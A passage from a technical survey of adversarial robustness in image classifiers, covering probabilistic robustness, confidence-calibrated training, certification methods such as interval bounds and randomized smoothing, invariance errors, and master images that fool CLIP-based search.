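The two measures can differ widely, as they do for the ordinary network. Attacks fooled it on every image, yet for 89.8% of the images it classified correctly, it also correctly classified at least 99% of randomly changed versions within 0.03. People could reasonably disagree about whether this network is brittle, depending on whether they are worried about camera noise or an attacker.

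From these results, Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness more than training designed for that purpose. However, their averages leave out images that a network misclassifies before any noise is added, and adversarial training produces more of these. Multiplying accuracy by probabilistic robustness gives the share of all test images that a network gets right both with and without noise. At γ = 0.03, this is 92.6% for the ordinary network, 93.3% after noise training and 83.5% after adversarial training. Noise training still leads adversarial training at γ = 0.08, by 85.6% to 82.1%, but adversarial training leads at γ = 0.12, by 79.5% to 66.4%. A user who mainly wants correct answers would therefore do better with noise training for small amounts of noise.

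Probabilistic robustness comes closer than adversarial accuracy to measuring a region because it estimates the share of a space that is classified correctly. But it covers only the space immediately around test images, and it counts correct predictions regardless of confidence. A similar measurement for static would need to specify which distribution to sample from.

### Does confidence signal stability?

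A network that is 99.99% confident about an image does not necessarily leave more room for error than one that is 60% confident. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, from October 2026, proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin, an arbitrarily small loss and an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant at the same image. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, and the local Lipschitz constant is the steepest rate at which the logits change between any two points near the image.

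The proof uses the two-class classifier described earlier, in which the correct logit is A − nd at distance d along one direction and the other logit is 0. The margin at the image is A and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᴬ), so a large A meets the first two conditions. The slope, n, can be arbitrarily large without affecting either condition.

The classifier in this example is fragile only when the slope n is large compared with A, because the boundary is at distance A/n. With A = 1,000,000 and n = 1,000, the slope is steep but the boundary is still 1,000 units away. Multiplying all the logits by 10 would raise the confidence without moving the boundary, because A and n would both grow tenfold. Confidence can therefore indicate stability only if the slope is similar from image to image, and by the theorem, nothing in the definition of a classifier ensures this.

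The same paper offers only indirect evidence that margin is a poor guide to stability in trained networks. It compares ways of choosing which images should receive adversarial training when there is time for only some of them. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of each batch selected, choosing by margin led to 31.9% accuracy under PGD, about the same as choosing at random. Choosing the images whose logits changed most under small alterations such as crops and flips led to 38.5%. Margin did better than random on CIFAR-100 and worse on a small version of ImageNet. The baselines were weak, since adversarial training on every image reached just 36.1%, compared with 49.5% against a shorter PGD attack for the ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues trained.

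A more direct test comes from particle physics. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, studied DeepJet, a network that examines sprays of particles called jets and decides whether a b-quark produced them. They chose 200 simulated jets that the network had attributed to b-quarks with at least 87% confidence. Half of these predictions were right and half were wrong. For each jet, the attack looked for new input values that minimise

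η + (p − g)²,

where η is the average squared change to the inputs, measured in units of their uncertainty, p is the confidence in the original class, and g = 0 is the target. Lowering p from 1 to 0 saves 1, so the attack does it only if the typical change is less than about one unit of uncertainty. The researchers then scaled all the uncertainties up or down by a factor s and recorded when each prediction gave way.

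Correctly classified jets kept their class up to larger values of s than misclassified ones did. Flek and colleagues show this with two average curves, each with a spread, and give no single figure for the difference. They found the same pattern in about 400 MNIST digits and in data from IceCube, a neutrino detector at the South Pole. IceCube had reported seven candidate tau neutrinos. One changed class at s below 1, as misclassified simulated events typically do, while the other six kept their class until s reached about 10. This fits IceCube's own estimate that about 0.5 of the seven would be background.

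The jet results suggest that stability provides information about correctness that a high confidence score does not. But the correct and wrong predictions were matched only in having confidence above 87%. In a two-class network, 87% confidence corresponds to a logit gap of 1.9, and 99.9% to a gap of 6.9. If more of the wrong predictions were near the lower end, smaller perturbations would change them even if the network's slope were the same everywhere. Comparing jets with nearly equal confidence would show whether this explains the difference.

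### Attacks that demand high confidence

The standard attack lowers confidence in the correct class and does not care where the probability goes. With ten classes, it would prefer an image with 1% for the correct class and 11% for each of the others to one with 20% for the correct class and 80% for a single wrong one. The loss is 4.6 for the first and 1.6 for the second. A system that rejects low-confidence inputs would catch the first image but accept the second. To find errors that pass such a check, Stutz and colleagues changed the attacker's problem to

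max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of max over k ≠ y of p_k(x + δ),

which is a search for the nearby point deepest inside the confident region of a wrong class.

Their defence, confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), trains a network to become uncertain as an attack moves away from an image. Half of each batch consists of unaltered images with their usual labels. The other half consists of images altered by the attack above, and for these the target is a blend of the correct label and equal probabilities for all K classes. The correct label has weight

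λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖_∞/ε))¹⁰.

At a tenth of the budget, λ is 0.35, so with ten classes the target confidence in the correct class is 41%. At half the budget, the target is 10.1%, almost the minimum of 10%. Ordinary adversarial training keeps the target at 100% throughout the budget, and Stutz and colleagues suspect that this causes the errors just beyond it. They expected a network trained to give low confidence at the edge of the budget to keep giving low confidence farther out.

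The table gives results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with the same rule for rejecting inputs as in the noise tests above. The adversarially trained network also saw unaltered images in half of each batch. Every row except the last gives an error rate:

| Test | Ordinary | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 7.4 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| Changes up to 0.03 per pixel value (as in training) | 100.0 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
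| Changes up to 0.06 per pixel value | 100.0 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Changes of total length up to 2 | 100.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Altered noise accepted | 83.3 | 75.0 | 0.0 |

CCAT did slightly worse than adversarial training against the attack used in training, but much better against attacks limited by the total length of the change. It also accepted none of the altered noise images. If these results hold up, CCAT would be a rare method that reduces errors near both photographs and noise images without losing accuracy.

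CCAT's low error rate seems to be partly due to the network being hard to search. On SVHN, the most successful single run of any attack gave CCAT an error rate of 23.6%, but taking the worst case over all runs for each image raised it to 39.1%. For adversarial training, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. CCAT trains the network so that its confidence drops steeply close to each image and its output is nearly constant farther away, where a gradient search makes little progress.

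*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, published in 2023, reports a stronger attack that tries several step sizes. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) measures robustness with detection, which treats the rejection of an altered image as a success for the network. The table compares the original attack with the stronger one on networks trained with CCAT, in per cent:

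| Dataset | Seen attacks, original | Seen attacks, stronger | Unseen attacks, original | Unseen attacks, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.5 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | 64.1 | 45.3 | 62.3 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.7 | 27.7 | 38.2 | 8.8 |

The main advantage claimed for CCAT was resistance to "unseen" attacks, meaning those that its training did not cover. Most of this advantage disappeared on the two colour-image datasets. No re-evaluation appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

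*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) raises a different objection, that CCAT calibrates confidence in the correct class during training but uses the confidence of the highest-scoring class at test time. These two confidences differ whenever the network misclassifies an input, so the test-time confidence may not follow the intended pattern on the inputs that should be rejected.

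The result on noise deserves similar caution. Stutz and colleagues searched within 0.03 of each noise image, and if the network's output is nearly constant there, PGD would have little gradient to follow. A search with larger steps might find confident errors in the same noise, as the stronger attack did near photographs.

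## What certified robustness proves about confident regions

An attack that finds no confident error may simply have searched badly, as the stronger tests of CCAT showed. A certificate removes this doubt for a stated set of inputs, because it is a proof that also covers inputs no attack has tried. The most common kind covers one image x and everything close to it:

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_∞ ≤ ε.

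Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which such a proof succeeds. It is a lower limit on accuracy against the best possible attacker, whereas adversarial accuracy is an upper limit.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation starts from the range of values that each pixel can take and works out, layer by layer, a range for the output of every unit. The network that Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use as a running example is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs and two hidden units:

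h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), output = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose a classifier chooses class A when the output is above 0.9 and class B otherwise. For the input (0.7, 0.3) the output is 1.4, so it chooses A. If each input can change by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. Then h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, h₂ between 0.2 and 0.6, and the output between 1.0 and 1.8. The whole range is above 0.9, which proves that the prediction stays at A.

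With changes of up to 0.2, the same calculation gives an output between 0.6 and 2.2, and the proof fails even though the prediction cannot change, so a failed proof is not evidence of an error. Both hidden units are active throughout this range, so the output equals 2x₁ and never falls below 1.0. The interval bounds are wider because they are computed as if h₁ and h₂ were independent, although x₂ raises one and lowers the other by the same amount.

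In a full layer with lower input bounds l and upper bounds u, the new bounds are

u′ = max(0, W₊u + W₋l + b) and l′ = max(0, W₊l + W₋u + b),

where W₊ holds the positive weights, W₋ the negative ones and b the offsets. The ranges tend to widen with every layer, so researchers train networks specifically to keep them narrow. This costs accuracy. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, cite 71.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images for a network trained this way with ε = 2/255, and 85.2% on SVHN with ε = 0.01. Their own ordinary networks reached 90.1% and 95.5%.

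### Randomized smoothing

In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described a certificate that does not depend on a network's layers, which makes it practical for large networks. Their method, randomized smoothing, builds a new classifier out of an existing one. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy and returns the class with the most votes. If the winning class has a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up has a share p_B, the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every image within a distance

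R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here distance means the total length of the change, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

The formula comes from the worst case, a network with a flat decision boundary. Among all networks that assign a share p_A of the noisy copies to class A, A's share falls fastest in this one as the input moves. After a move of length r, A's share is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). By the same argument, the runner-up's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These bounds are equal at r = R, so A still wins after any shorter move.

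With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.33 and −2.33, and R is about 0.58. A change of this length, spread evenly over the image, moves each pixel value by two to three 8-bit steps in a CIFAR-10 image and by less than half a step in an ImageNet photograph.

Measuring the true vote shares would require infinitely many noisy copies, so in practice p_A is a cautious estimate from a sample. If all of 1,000 copies are classified as A, the true share of A is at least 99.3% with 99.9% statistical confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62 for σ = 0.25. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 0.95. Because it relies on a sample, a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being false, unlike one from interval bounds.

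The vote share also differs from softmax confidence. If a network gives class A 51% confidence on every noisy copy, the vote is unanimous and the certified radius is as large as the sample size allows.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% against changes of length 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a separate network to remove the noise before classification.

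### Certificates for nonsense images

Neither method uses the image's reference label. Suppose a network labels 99% of the noisy copies of an image of static as "motorcycle". With σ = 0.25, the static gets the same radius of 0.58 as a motorcycle photograph with the same votes. The certificate is valid, and it proves that the smoothed classifier also labels everything within 0.58 of the static as a motorcycle.

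For the linear classifier with w = (2, 1), the radius can be a misleading sign of quality. A typical training example at (2, 1) is 2.2 from the decision boundary, so the prediction is constant within that distance. The point (−1000, 2005) has the same radius, though it is far from all the data. At (20, 10) the radius is 22.4, ten times that of the training example.

Not every fooling image would get a certificate. If a search has only just pushed an image of static over the confidence threshold, added noise may push it back below. But when a nonsense image is certified, the predictions are wrong throughout a ball around it, which is worse than a single error. Certified accuracy misses these cases because it is measured only on test images with known labels.

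### Changing the digit inside the certified radius

Certificates around genuine images rest on the unproven assumption that no image within the radius belongs to a different class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this assumption on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They took a 2019 network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4 and tried to turn digits into other digits with changes no larger than that ε.

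Their automatic attack never consults the network. For each of 100 test digits, it looks for the closest training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and uses it to alter the digit within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of these people agreed on a new label:

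| Budget per pixel value | Successful, automatic | Successful, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

On the automatic images at 0.4, the certified network kept the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with people on 63% of these images according to the paper's detailed results, or 60% according to its introduction. Balasubramanian and colleagues repeat the 60% figure. On the images altered by hand, the network agreed with people 12% of the time.

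These figures follow almost directly from the human study. A network that hardly ever changes its answer will disagree with people about as often as people change theirs, which was 37% of the time for the automatic images and 88% for the others. Any network with valid certificates on all these images would disagree with people about as often.

The size of the budget helps explain how such a certificate is possible. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are nearly black (0) or nearly white (1). A change of 0.4 can raise a black pixel to 0.4 and lower a white one to 0.6. A classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white would still give the same answer, but a person may see a new grey stroke and a faded old one. Some patterns in the data also survive changes of this size. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of pixels above 0.5 is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8 in MNIST, although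 people would hardly define an 8 that way.

Ordinary networks make these invariance errors too, but less often. On the successful images at a budget of 0.4, an undefended network's label matched the human label 51% of the time. The match rate was 8% for Binary-ABS, a defence that had 60% accuracy under attack at this budget in its original evaluation.

### Was the radius badly chosen?

Arguably, the fault lies in the radius of 0.4, and the certificate worked as intended. Tramèr and colleagues largely agree, calling the proof mathematically correct and recommending that budgets be chosen more carefully. Their results are also consistent with this view, since far fewer alterations succeeded at 0.3 than at 0.4.

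A smaller radius does not fully solve the problem. Even networks trained against changes of less than 0.1 did worse on the invariance examples than an undefended network. The right radius also differs between images. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns a given image into a clear member of another class. A certificate with a radius above ε* forces an error on that other image. A radius below ε* avoids this, but the network may still misclassify the image after a harmless change slightly larger than the radius. A 1 may need only one extra stroke to become a 7, while an 8 may have to change much more to become a 1, so any single radius for the whole dataset is a compromise.

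Changing the distance measure is not an easy solution either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard as finding a perfect classifier. With such a measure, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image, because the nearest example would always have the right label.

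The problem is less pressing for photographs, where certified radii are much smaller. In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes a change of length 19, nearly 40 times the radius of 0.5 in the smoothing results. Random noise of the same length is hard to see. A certified radius large enough to include that noise would also include the pineapple, but no network has a certified radius close to that size.

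Training may reduce both kinds of error. Tramèr and colleagues combined adversarial training with small rotations and shifts, which raised the network's agreement with people, though the undefended network still agreed with them more. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both when a network trains on adversarial examples and invariance errors at the same time, and recommends against training on one kind after the other. This training relies on labels from people, because the earlier algorithm for making invariance errors did not label its images correctly. Collecting those labels is expensive for large datasets.

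### Proofs about every confident input

A certificate around each test image leaves the rest of the input space unexamined. It would be natural to require the same prediction for any two inputs within ε of each other, but no classifier that predicts more than one class can meet this requirement, since inputs on either side of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. Confidence-based global robustness limits the requirement to confident inputs. Athavale and colleagues compare two versions, both of which cover all pairs x and y in a chosen box whose values differ by at most ε:

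- asymmetric: if the confidence at x is above τ, then x and y have the same predicted class
- symmetric: if the confidence at both x and y is above τ, then they have the same predicted class

They illustrate the difference with three pairs of neighbouring inputs:

| Pair | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, both with high confidence | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Different classes, one with high and one with low confidence | Violated | Satisfied |
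| Different classes, both with high confidence | Violated | Violated |

The symmetric version requires the confident regions of different classes to be more than ε apart. The asymmetric version also requires a gap of ε between each confident region and any input with another predicted class. For example, a classifier with one input x might have a logit gap of x. At τ = 0.75, its confident regions begin at 1.1 and −1.1, so they are 2.2 apart. With ε = 1.5, the symmetric version holds, but the asymmetric version fails because an input of 1.1 can move to −0.4, where the classifier predicts the other class with low confidence.

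Athavale and colleagues argue that the symmetric version is enough for a system that rejects low-confidence predictions or sends them to a person. This is true if the confident prediction is correct, but that prediction may be wrong. At τ = 0.99, for example, the panda photograph and the altered copy that the network labels a gibbon violate the asymmetric version but satisfy the symmetric one, because only the copy is in a confident region. A system with that threshold would reject the original photograph and accept the copy as a gibbon.

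To prove either version, their tool, TwoSafe, follows two inputs through the network at once. For an input value between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, it writes the pair as

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared term lets the pair move through the whole range together, and the separate terms let the two values differ by up to 0.1. Keeping track of shared terms avoids the loss in the interval example above, where it would give the exact range of 1.0 to 1.8. The tool also carries a separate bound on the difference between the two runs. ReLU units that may be on or off still require an approximation.

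In its last step, TwoSafe looks for a pair of outputs that would violate the property. A confidence above τ requires a logit lead of more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)) over every other class, so the tool can search using linear conditions on the logits. If these conditions have no solution for any pair of classes, the property holds. Otherwise, the tool checks for a real counterexample or splits the range of a, b or c and tries again.

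The researchers tested four networks with a limit of two hours per proof. One predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, one sorts particles at CERN, one advises aircraft on avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu), and one recognises human activities from wearable sensors. The table shows some of the results:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
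| Law | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.5 s | Proved, 2.0 s |
| CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | No answer | Proved, 58 s |
| CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved, 0.7 s | Proved, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | Proved, 6,742 s | Proved, 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 182 s | Proved, 146 s |
| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | No answer | Counterexample, 11 s |
| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | No answer | Proved, 11 s |
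| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Proved, 2.5 s | Proved, 7.2 s |

The previous tool had handled at most 15 hidden units, so this is a large advance, but it still falls far short of handling image classifiers. The activity network has fewer inputs than an MNIST digit has pixels, and with inputs running from −1 to 1, ε = 0.01 is only 1/200 of the range. A higher confidence threshold generally makes the proof easier because fewer inputs meet it.

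For the same reason, a proof can be empty, since both versions hold automatically if a network never reaches confidence τ inside the box. Athavale and colleagues found confident inputs for every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu results may be empty. A network that assigns everything to one class with 99% confidence would also pass. Global robustness limits how close confident regions can come to one another, but not how much static they contain.

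More computing power might not produce such proofs for ordinary image networks, because the property is probably false for them. Level Set Traversal produced images that ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one class, although their largest pixel difference from photographs of another class averaged only 0.046. If the network also classifies the photograph with high confidence, a pair at that distance violates both versions of the property at ε = 0.05.

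### Certified low confidence near unfamiliar images

To rule out confident answers on static or on photographs of other things, a certificate has to limit confidence itself. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that it stays low for every image within ε of a given unfamiliar one. They use interval bounds to calculate U_kl, the largest value that the logit of class k minus the logit of class l can reach in this neighbourhood. Confidence anywhere in it is then at most

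max over k of 1 / Σ_l exp(−U_kl).

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, confidence can be at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 23%. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, they proved that confidence cannot exceed 22.7% when each pixel value changes by up to 0.01.

Their training method, called GOOD, lowers this limit on a large collection of unrelated images while teaching the network its usual classes. For CIFAR-10, some images in the collection showed classes the network had to recognise, so demanding low confidence on the whole collection also lowered its confidence on genuine CIFAR-10 images. A variant called GOOD₈₀ applies the certified limit only to the easiest 80% of the unrelated images in each batch.

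To measure success, the researchers calculated the chance that a random CIFAR-10 test image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. A network that cannot tell them apart scores 50%. The table uses photographs from CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar images and gives all figures in per cent:

| Training | Accuracy | Unaltered | After attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
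| Low confidence on unrelated images | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

The attack raises the confidence of each unfamiliar image as far as it can within 0.01, while the guaranteed figure uses the proven limit on that confidence. The true worst case lies between the two. A guarantee of 42.3% is much better than the 11.0% that a network without certified training scores under attack, but it is still worse than chance. Results were far better where the classes are easier to distinguish from everything else. For house numbers (SVHN) with ε = 0.03, the guarantee was at least 97.3% on all four sets of unfamiliar images.

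GOOD₁₀₀, trained on MNIST digits, had a mean confidence of 27.1% on unseen letters of the alphabet, while an ordinary network had 91.5%. GOOD₁₀₀'s score was 99.0% on unaltered letters, but its guaranteed score at ε = 0.3 was only 3.3%. Part of this drop may be reasonable. Tramèr and colleagues turned a quarter of the digits into different digits by hand within the same ε, and it should be possible to turn some letters into digits too, in which case high confidence would be correct.

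The interval bounds restricted GOOD to fairly shallow networks. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this by leaving the main classifier uncertified. They add a small network that estimates the probability q that an image belongs to the familiar kind, and they combine the two as

p_k = q · (the main classifier's probability for k) + (1 − q)/K.

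Even if the main classifier is 100% confident, the combined confidence cannot exceed q + (1 − q)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and q proven to be at most 0.2, the combined confidence is at most 28%. Only the small network needs interval bounds, so the main classifier can be a ResNet-50.

The design also deals with the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. The small network's last layer has only negative weights, and its input features are never negative. As those features grow along a ray away from the data, q falls toward zero and the confidence in every class approaches 1/K. The proof requires at least one feature to change along the ray, which was true in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

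On CIFAR-10, the combined system had 95.0% accuracy, the same as an ordinary network. It scored 98.3% against house numbers without an attack, and its guaranteed score under attack was 53.3%. For a set of ImageNet animal photographs, the guarantee was 67.4% against aircraft and 57.5% against flowers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the guarantee was at most 22.5%. The attacks came within 1.4 percentage points of the guarantees, so a better proof method would hardly improve them.

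Better attacks can lower a score measured under attack, but not a guaranteed score. In 2020 Bitterwolf and colleagues measured a score of 88.0% after attack for a CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET, which lowers confidence near noise but offers no guarantee. Meinke and colleagues later used ACET to train a different network with different unrelated images, attacked it more thoroughly and got 4.6%. The changes in training may account for part of the gap.

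A detector can have a good ranking score and still fail at a fixed threshold. Meinke and colleagues found that when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, no method, including their own, gives a useful guarantee that the detector will reject altered unfamiliar ones. The certificates also cover only a small neighbourhood of each unfamiliar image chosen for checking, and an evolutionary search for fooling images can explore inputs outside those neighbourhoods.

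### Enclosing the region itself

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that produce them, so a confident region is the preimage of the high-confidence outputs. *PREMAP* (2024) contrasts finding a preimage with ordinary verification, which only gives a yes or no answer about a fixed set of inputs. Exact preimages take too long to compute, so preimage methods look for a simple set that either lies entirely inside the preimage or encloses it.

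These methods describe the target outputs with linear inequalities. The condition p_k ≥ τ can't be written exactly that way, but two sets of linear inequalities can bound it. With K classes, the logit for class k must exceed every other logit by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)) for the condition to hold, and a lead of at least ln((K − 1)τ/(1 − τ)) guarantees that it holds. For ten classes and τ = 0.99, these leads are 4.6 and 6.8.

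*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) bounds the network from below and above by linear functions of the input. An input is certain to belong to the preimage if the lower function meets the condition there, and certain to lie outside it if the upper function fails it.

For the network with two hidden units, consider the preimage of outputs of at least 1.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Since max(0, x₁ − x₂) is at least x₁ − x₂, the output is at least 2x₁. The preimage therefore contains all inputs with x₁ ≥ 0.75, which fill 25% of the square. Since max(0, x₁ − x₂) is also at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, every input in the preimage satisfies 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, which holds on 50% of the square. The preimage actually fills 28.1%. Cutting the square along the line x₁ = x₂ makes the network linear on each half, so the bounds become exact.

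In principle, bounds of this kind could determine how much of the input space a confident region fills, even when the share is too small for random sampling to measure. But each cut doubles the work, and a large network needs a great many cuts.

Methods that compute only outer bounds have handled larger networks. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) reports results for up to 167,000 neurons and 8,112 input values. On a small control problem, its method enclosed the states from which a system would hit an obstacle up to ten steps later. The method achieved an approximation ratio of 1.46 in 18 seconds, compared with 4,021 in 43 seconds for an earlier method. A valid outer bound can still be too loose to be useful, so tightness matters as well as network size.

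Proving that a classifier is never confident on static would also require a description of static that excludes photographs. These methods search within a box of inputs, and a box that contains every possible image of static, with each pixel anywhere from 0 to 1, also contains every photograph. A useful classifier has to be confident on some of those photographs, so a proof can't rule out confident answers across the whole box.

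### Choosing between certificates

The methods differ mainly in which inputs they cover and in what they prove about them:

| Method | Inputs covered | What it proves | Size reached | Confident errors left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | All images within ε of one image | The prediction is constant | Fairly shallow image networks | Nonsense images, invariance errors |
| Randomized smoothing | All images within a total length R of one image | The smoothed prediction is constant, with a small chance of error | ImageNet classifiers | Nonsense images, invariance errors |
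| Global robustness, asymmetric | All pairs in a box that differ by up to ε | No other class is predicted near a confident input | 500 hidden units | Nonsense images, invariance errors |
| Global robustness, symmetric | All pairs in a box that differ by up to ε | Confident regions of different classes are more than ε apart | 500 hidden units | The same, and confident errors beside low-confidence correct answers |
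| Certified low confidence | All images within ε of one unfamiliar image | Confidence stays below a limit | ResNet-50 with a small certified network | Adversarial examples near familiar images, unchecked nonsense images |
| Preimage bounds | A chosen box | Some inputs are inside the region or outside it | 167,000 neurons, outer bounds only | Any error inside the region, until someone checks the labels |

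Protecting against altered photographs requires a different proof from protecting against static, and a system can use both. Meinke and colleagues combined their detector with an adversarially trained classifier, which improved the detection of unfamiliar images with and without an attack. Even a combination of all six methods would not rule out invariance errors, because none of the proofs involves the reference label of any image other than the original. To get those labels for altered digits, Tramèr and colleagues had to ask 40 people what the digits showed.

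## When a confident error can be exploited

Certificates describe a network on its own. An exploit involves the larger system around it, which may crop or compress an image before the network receives it and may run other checks afterwards. The argument from a confident error to an exploit therefore needs four premises:

1. Someone can cause the error with inputs they control.
2. The error survives the system's processing.
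3. The system acts on the network's score.
4. The person who caused the error gains from that action.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues establish only the first, and only for someone who can submit a digital file and so control every pixel. A person in front of a camera has much less control, because lighting, lens and angle all change the picture. If photo album software files a user's picture of static under "motorcycle", the system has acted on a confident error, but nobody gains anything.

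### One image for many captions

CLIP, the network that scores how well an image matches a written description, is a good test of the argument because an image search engine can rank its results by that score alone. CLIP turns the image x and the caption c into two lists of numbers, g(x) and f(c), and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

s(x, c) = g(x)·f(c) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖f(c)‖).

A score of 1 means a perfect match and a score near 0 means the image and caption are unrelated, but in practice even a good match scores only about 0.3. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, suspected that this leaves room for unnatural images to score higher than any real one. They searched for single images that maximized the lowest score across a set of captions.

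Ten famous paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. One optimised image, unrecognisable to people, scored 0.54 or 0.55 with all ten titles. An altered photograph that still looked fairly natural scored 0.45 to 0.49. A third image, which the researchers found without using the network's weights, scored 0.32 to 0.38. It scored higher than the real painting for nine of the titles and tied with *Las Meninas* to two decimal places.

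The researchers then made images that each targeted 25 ImageNet classes at once, and compared them with the 1,250 validation photographs of those classes. The unrecognisable image outscored all but one of the photographs, the altered photograph all but three, and the image found without the weights all but 26. On the 975 classes the search had not targeted, the three images still outscored 74% to 89% of the photographs on average. Average scores stayed high when the researchers targeted up to 100 classes. They also succeeded against a CLIP version with a different image network and against two newer models of the same general type, BLIP and SigLIP, using new images for each model.

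Whether such an image causes an error depends on what the system compares. A classifier built on CLIP compares captions for one image, usually by multiplying the scores by about 100 and applying softmax. For the real *Mona Lisa*, the correct title scores 0.13 higher than the next one, so it gets more than 99.99% confidence. The unrecognisable image scores almost the same with all ten titles. Based on the rounded scores, no title would get more than about 18%, so a confidence threshold would reject the image. A search engine instead compares images for one caption, and for each of the ten titles it would rank the unrecognisable image above the real painting.

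An attacker may be able to get such an image into a search engine just by putting it online for the engine to collect. Finding one without the model's weights is laborious, since the search scored about 560,000 candidates for the ten titles and 1.4 million for the 25 classes. But an attacker would rarely need to do this, because the weights of the tested models are public. A system that crops its images might still remove much of the advantage, because what fools CLIP is spread over the whole picture, and Freiberger and colleagues found that covering or cropping part of it weakens the effect.

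They suggest that someone could use these images to bury pictures on a censored topic, advertise a product under a competitor's name or fill results with nonsense. One image covers many search terms, so an attacker would need far fewer of them than ordinary adversarial examples. The gain is plausible, but they did not try this on a live search engine, where other signals such as text and popularity might also affect the ranking.

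Their main remedy is to move the image and caption embeddings towards each other by a fixed amount, which closes part of the gap that keeps good matches near 0.3. The table gives the share of validation photographs that each image outscored, in per cent:

| Kind of image | Original CLIP | Same image, adjusted CLIP | New image made for adjusted CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognisable | 99.9 | 3.2 | 63.2 |
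| Altered photograph | 99.8 | 1.9 | 44.6 |
| Found without the weights | 97.9 | 1.3 | 38.6 |

The adjustment works against images made before it, but much less well against images made with knowledge of it. Even so, the damage to search results could be small. With 50 photographs in a class, an image that outscores 63% of them would rank about nineteenth, and few people scroll that far. But 63% is an average, so the image could still rank first for some captions.

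### Master fingerprints

Freiberger and colleagues borrowed the idea from fingerprint recognition, where the gain to an attacker is more obvious. The sensor on a phone is too small to capture a whole fingerprint, so the phone stores several partial prints of each finger and accepts a match with any of them. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) looked for a single artificial print that matches as many people as possible. They trained a generator on real fingerprints and then searched for its most successful output with an evolutionary algorithm, using one half of a dataset of 720 people and keeping the other half for testing.

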